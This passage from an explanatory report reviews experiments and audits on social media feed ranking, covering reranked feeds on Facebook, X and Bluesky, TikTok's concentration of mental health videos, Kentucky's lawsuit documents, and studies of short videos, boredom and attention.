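The experience score comes from four questions about the previous two weeks on each platform, not about life in general. People said whether they had experienced a meaningful connection with others, learned something useful or important, seen something that affected them negatively, and seen content they considered bad for the world. A drop of 0.038 SD would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to between the 48th and 49th.

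The effect on experience is small but more secure than the fall in polarisation. Stray and colleagues specified ten main outcomes in advance, and ten tests have a fair chance of producing at least one significant result by luck. If the significance threshold for each result were ten times as strict, the worse experience would still be significant, but the fall in polarisation would not. But the X experiment supports the polarisation result, and all five estimates are in the same direction.

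The effect on time spent differed by platform. Participants spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook, about 7% of their average there, and 0.32 minutes a day more on X, about 11%. Stray and colleagues conclude that X's usual ranking wasn't the best possible even for keeping people on the site. They don't know why the effect differed. Beckwith reports in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes* that Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker, in a comment on the X experiment, had warned that "what is true of Facebook might not be true of TikTok".

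More time didn't go with better experiences either. The Challenging Stereotypes ranking increased both the time people spent on X and the number of likes, shares and other responses there, the latter by 0.76 a day, almost 40% of the average. It also produced one of the two largest drops in the experience score. A company that judged this ranking by engagement on X would probably have launched it. But the paper doesn't report experience scores for each platform, so the bad experiences may have been on Facebook, where engagement fell.

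### Why the experience got worse

Add News and Challenging Stereotypes account for most of the drop. Stray and colleagues don't know why, but offer some guesses. Earlier research has linked negative news to negative emotions, and people may dislike posts that contradict what they believe. The new posts also came from accounts that participants hadn't chosen to follow, and may have displaced posts they valued. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a blog post announcing the results, adds that the team had no real opportunity to test the rankings on users first, and suggests that more news about the other side may be "kind of a downer".

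Displacement can't be the whole explanation. Add News didn't remove anything, though it pushed other posts further down. Diverse Approval also replaced political posts with posts from outside the person's feed, and its experience score fell by only 0.010 SD, which could easily be chance. The posts themselves may explain the difference, because Diverse Approval chose ones that both sides would probably enjoy, while Challenging Stereotypes chose ones likely to surprise or contradict the reader. That would fit the guess about unwelcome content, though nobody has tested it directly.

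The two rankings that only reordered existing posts didn't significantly worsen people's experience. One of them, "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic", also reduced polarisation, which makes it the most promising of the five.

Ranking hostile posts lower didn't make the experience better, perhaps because it removed no posts and moved posts about all subjects. A participant whose feed had few insults to begin with would mostly have seen a feed in an unfamiliar order, with posts that X or Facebook had expected them to like moved further down.

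### Turning down the loudest accounts on Bluesky

The social network Bluesky makes it much easier to test new rankings because it lets outsiders run their own feeds. *Paper Skygest* (2026), which describes a feed of posts about academic papers, explains how this works. When someone opens a custom feed, Bluesky sends that person's identifier to the feed's server, which returns a ranked list of posts. Bluesky places no restrictions on the list. Researchers therefore don't need an extension, and the feed can also reach people on their phones.

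William Brady, a psychologist at Northwestern University, and his colleagues used custom feeds for an experiment published in Nature in May 2026. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), they randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. The first ranked posts by engagement, to imitate the large platforms, and the second was chronological. The third reduced the influence of politically extreme users and of "super-posters", who post far more than most people. Engagement-based feeds tend to amplify these accounts because they are good at provoking a response.

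Two university accounts of the experiment describe the third feed differently. The press release says the feed also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. But Brady says in Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) that the team made no "top-down decision about content itself" and only evened out how much each user was heard. If the feed did penalise toxic posts, a fall in toxicity is partly by design. Otherwise, the fall shows that much of the toxicity in an engagement-based feed comes from a small number of accounts.

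Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement-based one increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. People who used it also came to see others in their network as more hostile to the other party. The new feed contained less toxicity and outrage than the engagement-based one throughout. After the election, its users also said they enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement-based feed did.

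Neither account gives the size of this difference or reports a difference before the election. The researchers also built the engagement-based feed used for comparison, and it may have been less enjoyable than one that a large company has spent years improving. Neither account establishes whether people enjoyed the new feed more than the chronological one, or reports results on wellbeing.

Still, it suggests that a less hostile feed doesn't have to be duller. Brady's feed and the two Prosocial rankings that only changed the order mainly used posts already circulating among the people and communities that participants had joined or might see anyway, and didn't add much outside material meant to improve them. The two rankings that did add such material worsened people's experience, perhaps because people can tell when a feed is trying to educate them.

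### Why anger changed but wellbeing didn't

No experiment has yet found that a single ranking changes people's anger in the moment but not their wellbeing. Piccardi and colleagues measured emotions but not wellbeing, and *Down-ranking Polarizing Content Lowers Emotional Temperature on Social Media* (Piccardi, 2025) lists mental health and life satisfaction as subjects for future work. Stray and colleagues measured wellbeing precisely, but with different rankings and much less exposure.

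About once a week, a survey question could also appear inside the feed, and one of those in rotation asked whether reading the platform that day had made people feel angry, sad or disgusted. The rankings had no significant effect on the answers, but there were only 2,297 answers, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.57 to 0.54. If those are points on the five-point answer scale, this survey could easily have missed a change as large as the one in the X experiment, which would be only about 0.2 points. The question also appeared at no particular moment, while the survey on X came directly after the position of a hostile post.

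Stray and colleagues measured wellbeing with the WHO-5, a standard questionnaire that asks how often in the past two weeks people have felt cheerful, calm and active, woken up rested, and had a daily life full of things that interest them. The average effect was −0.003 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.040 to 0.034. The experiment therefore rules out an average improvement as large as the 0.06 SD that people gained by leaving Facebook.

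But the experiment rules this out only for very short daily exposure. Participants spent an average of about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook, 3 on X and just under 2 on Reddit in the browser with the extension. Before the experiment, the median was 2.6 minutes a day on Facebook and under a minute on each of the others, so a minority of heavy users raised the averages. About half the participants said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media. For someone who spends 90 minutes, ten minutes of reordered feeds is a ninth of the total. If reordering the whole 90 minutes would improve wellbeing by 0.05 SD, and the benefit is proportional to time, reordering ten would improve it by less than 0.006 SD. Detecting that reliably would take about 90 times as many participants.

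The questionnaire may also cover parts of life that the feed barely affects. A calmer ranking on a laptop is unlikely to determine whether someone wakes up rested. The experience questions covered the same two weeks and showed a change, which suggests that participants could report an effect when asked about the platform. That change was for the worse, so there was also little reason to expect these particular rankings to improve people's lives.

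Finally, even if the anger is real, it may make almost no difference to a person's day. Participants in the X experiment had X open for an average of 44 minutes a day. If moving hostile posts down lowered anger by 5 points on a 100-point scale for all of that time and had no effect afterwards, the average reduction over 16 waking hours would be about 0.2 points. The true average could be smaller, because the 5-point drop applies to the moments just after a hostile post would have appeared, or larger, if people stay irritable after closing the app.

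The X experiment found no clear difference the day after, even on a question about the past week's social media use, which makes long-lasting anger less likely. On present evidence, reordering feeds most likely has a brief emotional effect on most people and little or no effect on their general wellbeing. Participants got only a small dose of the reordered feed, so a modest effect is still possible if a platform changed the ranking in its phone app for everyone, as is a larger one among heavy users of hostile political feeds.

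An experiment could test this by changing the feed people use on their phones and asking how they feel at random times, including hours after they last opened the app. Bluesky now makes it possible to change the feed this way. Several members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge are building GreenEarth, an open-source recommender system for Bluesky and related apps, which would let people choose such feeds for everyday use.

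## TikTok: the For You feed and repeated exposure to distressing themes

The feeds on Facebook and X draw partly on the accounts a person follows. TikTok's For You feed can work without that information, because it infers people's interests mainly from how long they watch each video. When researchers ran test accounts that lingered on sad or mental health videos, those themes soon took up nearly half the feed. There is much less evidence on whether people who are already depressed or have an eating disorder see more of these videos than others do, or on whether the videos worsen their condition.

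### Learning from every swipe

TikTok fills the screen with one video, and the user swipes to see the next. Every video therefore produces a response, whether the person swipes away after two seconds, watches to the end or plays it again. Someone who watches 20-second videos for half an hour gives TikTok 90 of these responses without pressing a button. On a feed that shows several posts at once, a pause doesn't reveal which post the person is looking at, and most posts get no response.

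In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested how strongly TikTok's For You feed responds to what an account watches. Their automated accounts followed nobody and liked nothing. Each searched for a topic, watched 25 of the results, and then scrolled through 200 videos in the feed, watching those on the topic to the end and skipping the rest. Cooking videos made up 44.5% of the feed for the account that watched them and 8.5% for an account that skipped everything. The figures were 44.5% and 1.5% for sports betting, and 38% and 1.5% for fitness.

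A document for TikTok employees, leaked to the New York Times in 2021, explains how the company turned such responses into an order. Smith, in *How TikTok reads your mind*, lists the algorithm's four goals as value to the user, long-term value to the user, value to creators and value to the platform. Gizmodo reproduces the formula:

score = (P_like × V_like) + (P_comment × V_comment) + (E_playtime × V_playtime) + (P_play × V_play)

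The press reports don't define P, E or V. P is probably the predicted chance of an action, E the expected viewing time and V the weight TikTok gives to each. If so, the equation is the same kind of weighted sum that Facebook and X use. None of its four terms measures how the viewer felt. TikTok confirmed that the document was genuine, but the document calls the equation "highly simplified", and without the values of V nobody can tell how many seconds of viewing count as much as one comment.

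### The American version in 2026

Since January 2026 a separate company has run TikTok's algorithm in the United States, under a deal to satisfy a law against Chinese control of the app. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, keeps 19.9% of the new company, and the investors Silver Lake, Oracle and MGX hold 15% each. An earlier version of the plan, reported by Fortune (2025), would have given the company a licensed copy of the algorithm. Silver Lake's announcement, *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, says the company will retrain the algorithm on American users' data, keep it in Oracle's cloud and make its own moderation decisions.

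The Department of Justice's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), a legal opinion from July, describes the retraining as under way, relying on a letter from the new company's own lawyer. Retraining changes the predictions, P and E in the formula, but it needn't change the weights. Neither document gives the weights or explains whether the American feed now has different goals. So audits of American accounts from before the change may not describe what Americans see today, and audits in Europe cover a separately run version.

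### How watching becomes a rabbit hole

A teenager who has just been through a break-up gets a video of someone crying about theirs, and watches to the end because it feels familiar. Someone unhappy with their body might replay a fitness video to compare themselves with the person in it. TikTok records a long view in both cases, just as it would if they had loved the video, and recommends more videos like it.

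A simple hypothetical model shows how quickly sad videos can build up in a teenager's feed. The feed comes in rounds of 100 videos, and 5 of the first 100 are sad. The teenager finishes 60% of the sad videos and 30% of the others. In each new round, the software sets the share of sad videos to their share of the videos she finished in the previous round. On average, she finishes 3 sad videos and 28.5 others in the first round, so sad videos make up 3 ÷ 31.5, or about 10%, of the second round.

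| Round | Sad videos, no limit | Sad videos, limit of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 17% | 17% |
| 4 | 30% | 20% |
| 5 | 46% | 20% |
| 6 | 63% | 20% |

The share of sad videos grows even though her behaviour never changes, because the software counts finished videos and she finishes more sad ones when it shows her more of them. A real feed is more complicated, partly because exploration keeps bringing in other subjects.

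The 20% limit stops the growth but doesn't remove the interest the software has inferred, so if TikTok lifted the limit after round 6, the share would jump to 33% in the next round. The limit's effect also depends on how the software labels videos. If it treats break-ups, loneliness and sleeplessness as three separate themes, each can fill 20% of the feed, so 60% of what the teenager sees can still be sad.

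Critics of TikTok often fail to distinguish three claims: that the feed concentrates on a theme once someone watches it, that vulnerable people see more distressing videos than others, and that seeing these videos worsens people's wellbeing. The evidence for each differs greatly.

### The feed does concentrate on a theme

For *Driven into the Darkness* (2023), Amnesty International and its technical partners set up 40 automated accounts registered as 13-year-olds, half in the United States and half in Kenya, and analysed 31 of them. Each account ran for just under an hour a day for ten days. Some rewatched videos with terms or hashtags related to mental health and skipped everything else, while others showed no interest in the subject.

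After five or six hours, almost half the videos recommended to the interested accounts were about mental health and potentially harmful, roughly ten times as many as the other accounts got. In a manual review of 540 of the recommended videos, the potentially harmful share rose from 17% in the first hour to 44% in the tenth.

The process was faster when a person scrolled. On an American account, the 20th video appeared less than three minutes after the start, and 57% of the videos from then on were related to mental health. On a Kenyan account, the change took 20 minutes, but 72% of the videos in the next 40 minutes were about mental health struggles.

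Because the automated accounts differed in what they rewatched, the comparison is good evidence that rewatching changed the feed. Its main weakness is that few teenagers rewatch every sad video and skip everything else. "Potentially harmful" is also a broad category, since it includes videos that might be bad for someone who already has mental health problems but that many other viewers might find harmless.

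Amnesty International repeated the manual test in France for *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025). A researcher used three accounts registered to 13-year-olds and watched posts about sadness or mental health twice. TikTok steered all three accounts into depressive content within an hour, and within three to four hours it had shown videos romanticising suicide or describing methods. Particle.news' *Amnesty France Files DSA Complaint* reports a faster change, with mental health videos making up most of the feeds after 15 to 20 minutes. The test shows that this can happen, but three accounts are too few to estimate how often it does.

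Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026), in *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, compared different ways of responding to the same videos. In the first week of January 2026, they ran 30 new accounts with American internet addresses, each scrolling through about 40 videos a day. On the first day, half the accounts searched for phrases such as "I feel depressed and lonely" and half for phrases such as "depression help". After that, a language model identified mental health videos as they appeared, and each account followed one of three rules:

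| Rule | Mental health videos in the feed |
|---|---|
| Watch them for 25 seconds longer than other videos | About 45% |
| Watch every video for about 7 seconds | 16–20% |
| Skip them and watch other videos for longer | 11–13% |

What an account searched for made little difference to these totals, but it did affect the mix of videos. Among the accounts that kept watching, those that had expressed distress got more potentially harmful videos than supportive ones. Those that had asked for help got more supportive videos, but still got some potentially harmful ones, including some about suicide and self-harm.

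Jamie and colleagues conclude that one search has a lasting effect on the feed even of someone who avoids the subject. Their design can't establish that, because every account searched on the first day. Some of the 11–13% may be mental health content that any new user would get. Even the accounts that "skipped" a video had to play it for about seven seconds while the software classified it, which TikTok could have counted as mild interest. The software's labels were also only moderately accurate, especially for harmful content, though that matters less for comparisons between accounts.

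Saffari and Pierri (2026), in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, also found that a search alone has little lasting effect on the For You feed. They had accounts in France, Italy and Sweden scroll the feed, search for harmful keywords and scroll again. Between 35% and 56% of the search results were harmful, but the share of harmful videos in the feed then returned to its earlier level. The accounts moved on from each video within about a second, so they gave TikTok almost no sign of interest in the results.

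### Do vulnerable people see more of it?

Audits use automated accounts, so they can't directly answer questions about vulnerable people. They can test whether TikTok shows fewer harmful videos to accounts registered to children. In *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok*, Xue, Corso and colleagues (2025) report minimal differences between youth and adult accounts, though they call the result preliminary.

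Saffari and Pierri compared accounts aged 13, 16, 19 and 40. In France, about 23% of the videos were harmful at every age when the accounts only scrolled. In Italy the figure was 27.9% at 13 and 48.6% at 19, and in Sweden it rose from 24% to 38% between those ages. These figures are weak evidence about distress, because the most common harmful content was sexually suggestive. A language model labelled the videos, and its labels matched those of human reviewers only moderately, scoring 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

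The Washington Post collected the watch histories of nearly 900 American TikTok users, covering 14.8 million videos, for an investigation republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *TikTok's mental health 'rabbit hole'* (2025). Reporters sorted the videos by keywords. For each mental health video, they counted how many of the previous 50 videos and how many of the next 50 were also about mental health. They then compared videos that people had watched almost to the end with videos they had skipped.

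It took 2.2 skips on average to undo the effect of watching one mental health video, compared with 1.3 for a video about cats or politics. If a full view were followed by 0.22 more mental health videos in the next 50 videos, each skip would remove only 0.10. A person who finished one such video and skipped the next two would still get slightly more of them than before.

TikTok called the method incomplete and said it doesn't "reflect the reality of how our recommendation system works". The data do have a weakness, because the Post observed what people did rather than running an experiment. Someone having a bad week may watch a video about anxiety, search for the subject and like several posts, all of which would affect the next 50 videos. Laura Edelson, a computer scientist who worked with the Post on related research, suggests that the theme also persists because people want it only some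 of the time and so give the feed conflicting evidence.

The users were volunteers, and the analysis didn't compare people with a mental health condition to people without one. "Mental health" also included ADHD and autism, so many of these videos weren't distressing. About one in 11 videos in participant Amy Russell's feed was about mental health. She wanted fewer ADHD videos, but they had also led her to a diagnosis and treatment that she says improved her life.

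*AutoLike* (2025) summarises a survey by Pruccoli and colleagues of 78 TikTok users with eating disorders at an Italian treatment centre for children and adolescents. Of these users, 43% said the app had shown them unsolicited videos promoting eating disorders as a lifestyle, and 59% said TikTok content had lowered their self-esteem. The survey relied on memory and had no comparison group, so it cannot show what share of patients' feeds these videos made up or how those feeds differed from other teenagers' feeds.

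Even so, vulnerable people probably see more distressing videos. The feed shows people more of what they linger on, and someone who is depressed has more reason to linger on a video about depression. A direct test would compare the viewing records of people with and without a diagnosis and check whether any difference is larger than their own choices would explain.

### Does seeing it make people worse?

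Some users and parents are sure that TikTok's feed does harm. Kailey Stephen-Lane, who has obsessive compulsive disorder, told the Post that she had to stop using TikTok for a time because videos about her symptoms were making them worse. For its 2025 report, Amnesty International interviewed young people in France who had been through depression or self-harm, and the parents of two girls who died by suicide at 15. Eleven French families are suing TikTok over harm to their children.

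These accounts are worth taking seriously, but they can't show how the same person would have fared with a different feed. Someone whose depression is getting worse may watch more videos about it, so exposure and symptoms can increase together even if the videos have no effect.

The evidence about body image is somewhat stronger. Kaplan and colleagues cite earlier research in which exposure to harmful fitness and dieting content increased people's dissatisfaction with their bodies. That research concerns the effect of the videos, however people come across them. To attribute this harm to the ranking, one would also have to show that people would have seen fewer of these videos under a different ranking.

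Researchers can't ethically fill a depressed teenager's feed with videos about suicide, but they could remove some of these videos for a randomly chosen group and track everyone's symptoms. Browser extensions like those used on X can't reorder the feed in TikTok's phone app, so this experiment would be easiest to run with TikTok's cooperation.

### The documents in Kentucky's lawsuit

In October 2024, Kentucky and more than a dozen other American jurisdictions sued TikTok, accusing it of harming young users. Kentucky had redacted its complaint so poorly that a local radio station could copy and paste the confidential text before a judge sealed the document. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) reports what that text contained.

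According to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, TikTok used the term "habit moment" for the point at which a new user has watched 260 videos within their first week. The figure came from internal presentations about increasing retention. Because some videos last only 8 seconds, Kentucky's investigators argued that "in under 35 minutes, an average user is likely to become addicted".

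People can watch 260 videos in just under 35 minutes only if they watch the shortest ones, at 8 seconds each. At 30 seconds per video, it would take over two hours, and people have a week to reach 260.

Inferring addiction from retention is a bigger problem. People who watch 260 videos in a week probably liked the app from the start, so reaching that number may predict regular use without causing it. People can also return to an app often and still be able to stop if it harms them. The complaint has better evidence of compulsive use elsewhere. An internal group at TikTok called such use "rampant", and the company's own research found a correlation between it and increased anxiety and poorer memory.

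Other documents describe how TikTok staff tested the ranking themselves, much as Amnesty did in its manual test. One employee followed several accounts of the kind known as "painhub" and "sadnotes" and reported being in a "negative" filter bubble after 20 minutes. The employee also reported feeling sadder afterwards, although they had been in good spirits lately. This is one person's impression, but it shows that people inside the company knew about the problem. The safety presentation in which employees warned about harmful content dates from 2020, three years before Amnesty's first audit.

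The complaint also alleges that TikTok changed its algorithm after an internal report found too many "not attractive subjects" in the For You feed. If so, some of the pressure on body image came from a change to everyone's feed, and users would have been exposed to it regardless of which videos they lingered on.

TikTok tested a prompt that appears after teenagers have used the app for 60 minutes in a day. Average use fell from 108.5 minutes a day to 107. Kentucky alleges that TikTok's first measure of the prompt's success was public trust, and that the company planned to "revisit the design" if use fell by more than 10%.

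TikTok's spokesman, Alex Haurek, said the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context". He pointed to safeguards such as default time limits, parental controls and the removal of suspected underage users. He also criticised news organisations for publishing sealed material. The objection about context is hard to assess because the public has seen mainly excerpts and summaries chosen by the state. It is weaker for the time-limit test because the result of that test is a number.

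### Do the limits and controls work?

TikTok said in December 2021 that it was testing ways to space out videos on themes such as sadness, break-ups and extreme dieting, which may be fine one at a time but harmful in clusters. This practice, often called dispersion, resembles the 20% limit in the model above. TikTok hasn't said how much of the feed one theme may take up.

The audits indirectly test whether TikTok limits distressing themes much more strictly than harmless ones. Mental health videos reached about 45% of the feed in January 2026, almost the same share as cooking videos reached in the experiment by Kaplan and colleagues. With a much stricter limit, the mental health share would probably have been clearly lower. But the two studies used different methods, so the similarity may be a coincidence. Dispersion may still prevent several mental health videos from appearing in a row,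 or keep their share from rising well above half.

Users can mark a video "Not Interested", block videos that contain certain keywords, or refresh the feed, which resets its recommendations. A newer menu, Manage Topics, lets them see more or less of 12 subjects, but the Post found that mental health isn't one of them.

Kaplan and colleagues compared pressing TikTok's "Not Interested" button with skipping videos. They copied an account's viewing history to new accounts by replaying it to TikTok's servers, so all the copies started with the same inferred interests. In a first trial, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for those that skipped them and 4.75% for those that pressed the button. The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from the percentage for an account with no known interests.

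The researchers then ran five larger trials for each of three topics. After rejecting a topic for 200 videos, some accounts started watching it again while their copies kept rejecting it. The researchers counted a relapse when the account that had resumed watching got significantly more videos on the topic than its copy did.

| Topic | "Not Interested" worked better than skipping | Relapse after skipping | Relapse after "Not Interested" |
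|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Most people who start watching recipes again would want the feed to show them more, since they have probably changed their mind. The same response is worse for someone recovering from a gambling problem or an eating disorder, who may linger on a video in a weak moment after weeks of avoiding the subject. The "Not interested" button gave more lasting protection than skipping did, but users have to find it in the Share menu or press and hold the video.

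As in the automated test of YouTube's buttons, these accounts rejected every video on the topic, which made them far more persistent than most people. Stephen-Lane said that pressing the button no longer seemed to work for her. In a poll of 1,000 people aged 13 to 25 that Amnesty commissioned in France, 69% had tried to avoid toxic content on social media, but only one in five said they had succeeded.

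The experiment also didn't include sad or mental health videos, which the Post's data suggest are harder to get rid of than most. It didn't test keyword filters or the refresh option either. A refresh may clear the old viewing history, but if the person still lingers on the same kind of video afterwards, the feed can start showing more of it again. In Amnesty's manual tests, the feeds of new accounts with no viewing history took between 3 and 20 minutes to fill with mental health videos.

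## Experiments on feeds and attention

Claims that feeds damage attention may refer to which posts people look at while scrolling, how well they concentrate just after closing the app, or how well they concentrate in general. A randomised experiment gives good evidence that a post's position affects whether people choose to read it. Small laboratory experiments suggest that swiping quickly through short videos can make people forget what they meant to do next. Claims about lasting damage depend mostly on studies that measured people only once, which can't establish cause and effect.

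### Position in the feed

On a live platform, the effect of a post's appeal is hard to separate from the effect of its position, as in the YouTube data described earlier. *The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Saha and colleagues, 2025) separated the two using screenshots of r/popular, Reddit's page of trending posts.

The analysis covers 585 American adults who had used Reddit. Each person saw three screenshots of ten posts and had two minutes per screenshot to pick one to three posts they wanted to read more about. The researchers rotated the order of the same ten posts, so the post one participant saw first might be seventh for another. They also hid the number of upvotes and comments from some participants.

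The published counts imply that participants picked the top post about 36% of the time and posts in sixth to tenth place about 23% of the time, a fall of roughly a third. The odds of picking a post fell by more, about 40%, because odds divide the chance of picking it by the chance of not picking it.

Few participants knew that position had affected their choices. Only 27 of the 585 named it as a reason, while 550 named the content. Yet position mattered at least as much as some of their interests. Participants' odds of picking a post were 40% higher if it was on a topic they had said they liked. Moving a post from the lower half to first place raised the odds by about 67%, and moving it the other way lowered them by 40%. Only being from a community the participant already visited had a clearly larger effect, raising the odds by 110%, though that estimate is imprecise.

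Showing upvotes and comment counts had no detectable effect. The estimate was a 14% rise in the odds, but the 95% interval ran from a 23% fall to a 63% rise, so a sizeable effect in either direction remains possible. Most of the posts had tens of thousands of upvotes, so the numbers were little help in choosing between them. Position also had no detectable effect on how relevant, trustworthy or well made people thought a post was. But participants gave these ratings in a pop-up window that covered the feed, and by then they may have forgotten where the post had been.

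Chan and colleagues measured what people chose from still images but did not track their eyes. The result is good evidence that order affects what people read on a page that shows several posts. TikTok shows one video at a time, so position probably matters there mainly because people stop before they reach the later videos.

### Forgetting an intention after a break

Prospective memory is the ability to remember a plan at the right moment, such as ringing the dentist after a break at work. Chiossi, Haliburton and colleagues (2023) tested it in 60 German speakers aged 19 to 34 in *Short-Form Videos Degrade Our Capacity to Retain Intentions*.

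Participants saw strings of letters and pressed one key for real words and another for invented ones. If the German word for blue, purple or green appeared, they had to remember to press a special key for that colour instead. During a ten-minute break halfway through, some rested without a screen, some scrolled their own Twitter feed, some watched a single YouTube video chosen from ten, and 15 used their own TikTok feed.

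In the TikTok group, accuracy on the colour words fell from 80% before the break to 49% after it. The other groups showed no significant drop, and after the break they scored about 95% (rest), 98% (Twitter) and 83% (YouTube). No group got significantly worse at telling real words from invented ones, so the TikTok users could still do the main task but often failed to follow the extra instruction.

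Chiossi and colleagues describe the TikTok group's score as only slightly better than guessing. That seems too harsh, because someone who had completely forgotten the instruction would press the ordinary key for a real word and score close to zero.

The drop is very large, but its true size is uncertain because each group had only 15 people. An experiment that small can reliably detect only differences of about 1 standard deviation or more, and small experiments that do find an effect tend to overestimate it. The researchers also didn't assign the apps entirely at random. Participants got either the app they had used most in the previous week or the rest condition, so everyone in the TikTok group was a regular TikTok user and may respond differently to interruptions than other people do.

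The Twitter group scrolled their own feeds, which changed subject rapidly, and did no worse afterwards. Rapid changes of subject therefore don't seem to be enough to cause the problem, at least when the posts are mostly text. The YouTube group watched video without changing subject and also showed no significant drop. Chiossi and colleagues suspect that the combination of video and fast switching causes the drop. But only the TikTok group watched videos that an algorithm had chosen for them, so the experiment can't separate the effects of format and personalisation.

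A follow-up by Barton and Smyth (2025), *Context-switching in short-form videos*, supports the explanation about switching. They gave 45 people the same kind of task. One group could switch between short videos freely, another could switch only a limited amount, and a control group watched none. Memory for the instruction got worse after unlimited switching and improved after limited switching. If short videos were harmful in themselves, memory should have got worse in both video groups.

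The follow-up is about as small as the original, and the improvement is hard to explain. Practice could have raised scores the second time, but it should have helped the other groups too. Barton and Smyth suggest that their findings could inform the case for regulating platforms with fast switching. A larger replication and a test of how long the forgetting lasts should come first.

### Why switching can make people more bored

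People often swipe to the next video because they are bored with the current one. *Fast-Forward to Boredom* (Tam and Inzlicht, 2024) reports seven experiments, with 1,223 participants in total, that tested whether swiping relieves boredom.

In the first study, 140 American adults spent ten minutes watching a set of boring videos and ten watching a set of interesting ones. They skipped to the next video an average of 9.6 times in the boring set and 6.3 in the interesting one, so boredom does lead to switching. In the second, 231 students imagined watching with and without the option to switch. They expected to be less bored if they could switch, and 81% said they would choose to have the option.

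The other five experiments tested that expectation. Each participant spent one period with a single video or article and another in which they could switch or skip, and rated their boredom from 1 to 7 after each period. The last column of the table shows the average difference between the two ratings, divided by how much that difference varied between people.

| Participants | What they could do | Boredom without switching | Boredom with switching | Effect (SD) |
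|---|---|---|---|---|
| 159 students | Skip between 5-minute videos | 3.26 | 3.72 | 0.25 |
| 166 students | Skip within a 50-minute video | 3.02 | 3.47 | 0.23 |
| 174 students | Use YouTube as usual | 2.49 | 2.74 | 0.16 |
| 178 adults | Skip between articles | 2.57 | 2.58 | 0.01 (not significant) |
| 175 adults | Skip between 5-minute videos | 2.38 | 2.40 | 0.01 (not significant) |

Students were therefore wrong about what would bore them, though the effects were small. In the first two experiments, they also found the videos less absorbing, satisfying and meaningful when they could switch. On YouTube, where they could choose videos that interested them, none of these ratings changed significantly.

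On average, the effect disappeared in the two older and more varied groups, where people were more bored in whichever period came second. In the last experiment, people who began with a single video rated their boredom 2.04, while those who watched a single video after choosing among 14 others rated it 2.69. Tam and Inzlicht suggest that people may have found the restriction more frustrating after having had a choice. People may also have grown more bored as the experiment went on. In the first period alone, boredom was higher with switching in both groups, but the difference was statistically significant only for articles.

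These experiments also differ considerably from a TikTok feed. The videos that Tam and Inzlicht supplied were mostly five-minute documentaries in a fixed order, and on YouTube the typical participant clicked on only two videos in ten minutes. The results are still consistent with the case for variety in a sequence, because a varied playlist usually changes subject when an item ends, whereas these participants could abandon items partway through.

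### What the large meta-analyses measure

None of these experiments can show whether years of short videos weaken concentration. The usual evidence for that claim is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many earlier studies. *Feeds, feelings, and focus* (2025), published in Psychological Bulletin, covers 71 studies and 98,299 people. It reports these average correlations with short-video use, where a negative number means that heavier users did worse:

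| Outcome | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Cognition overall | −0.34 |
| Attention | −0.38 |
| Inhibitory control (holding back an impulse) | −0.41 |
| Mental health overall | −0.21 |
| Stress | −0.34 |
| Anxiety | −0.33 |

If both measures follow a normal distribution, a correlation of −0.38 means that about 62 of every 100 people with above-average use have below-average attention, compared with 50 if there were no link. About 57 of every 100 have below-average overall mental health. The meta-analysis found no link with body image or self-esteem, which, according to its abstract, may reflect the variety of videos and creators.

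The result for attention comes from an analysis of cognition that used only 14 of the 71 studies, according to the American opinion magazine Reason (2025). All 14 were from China, so even if the result is right, it's unclear whether it applies elsewhere.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Association Between Short-Form Video Use and Mental Health*, show that the correlation between short-form video use and anxiety depends on how "use" is defined. Their review covers 96,676 people in 58 studies, 55 of them from China. Fifty-two studies measured addiction to short videos, but only 15 measured daily use. The average correlation with anxiety was 0.26 across all measures, but −0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.18 to 0.14) for routine use, meaning time or frequency.

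Part of the correlation with addiction may come from how researchers define addiction. Tang and colleagues describe problematic use as involving psychological dependence, emotional distress and impaired functioning. Someone already distressed is therefore more likely to count as a problematic user, and also tends to score higher on anxiety. A person who happily watches for two hours a day may not count as one.

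Even if viewing were measured perfectly, a correlation between short-video use and poor attention couldn't show which causes the other. Short videos might weaken attention, people who concentrate poorly might prefer short videos, or something else, such as bad sleep, might cause both. For example, Tang and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.42 between boredom and short-video use, and experiments by Tam and Inzlicht suggest that boredom both leads to switching and results from it.

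Studies that follow the same people for months can show which change came first. Only four of the 58 studies that Tang and colleagues reviewed did so, and one more tested an intervention. Tang and colleagues used only the initial measurements from these five, to match the rest, so their averages don't measure change over time. They also left out experiments that assigned what people watched. The two experiments from 2025, by Chan and colleagues and by Barton and Smyth, manipulated what people saw or did, but they measured immediate effects, so they don't show whether concentration in general gets worse.

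### The same videos in a different order

The experiments also provide little evidence about personalised ranking. Chan and colleagues changed the order of posts without tailoring it to anyone. Barton and Smyth, and Tam and Inzlicht, changed how freely people could switch, which is part of the format. Two experiments included personalised videos, but neither compared them with unpersonalised ones in the same format. Chiossi and colleagues changed the format along with the personalisation, and all participants in Tam and Inzlicht's YouTube experiment had personalised recommendations.

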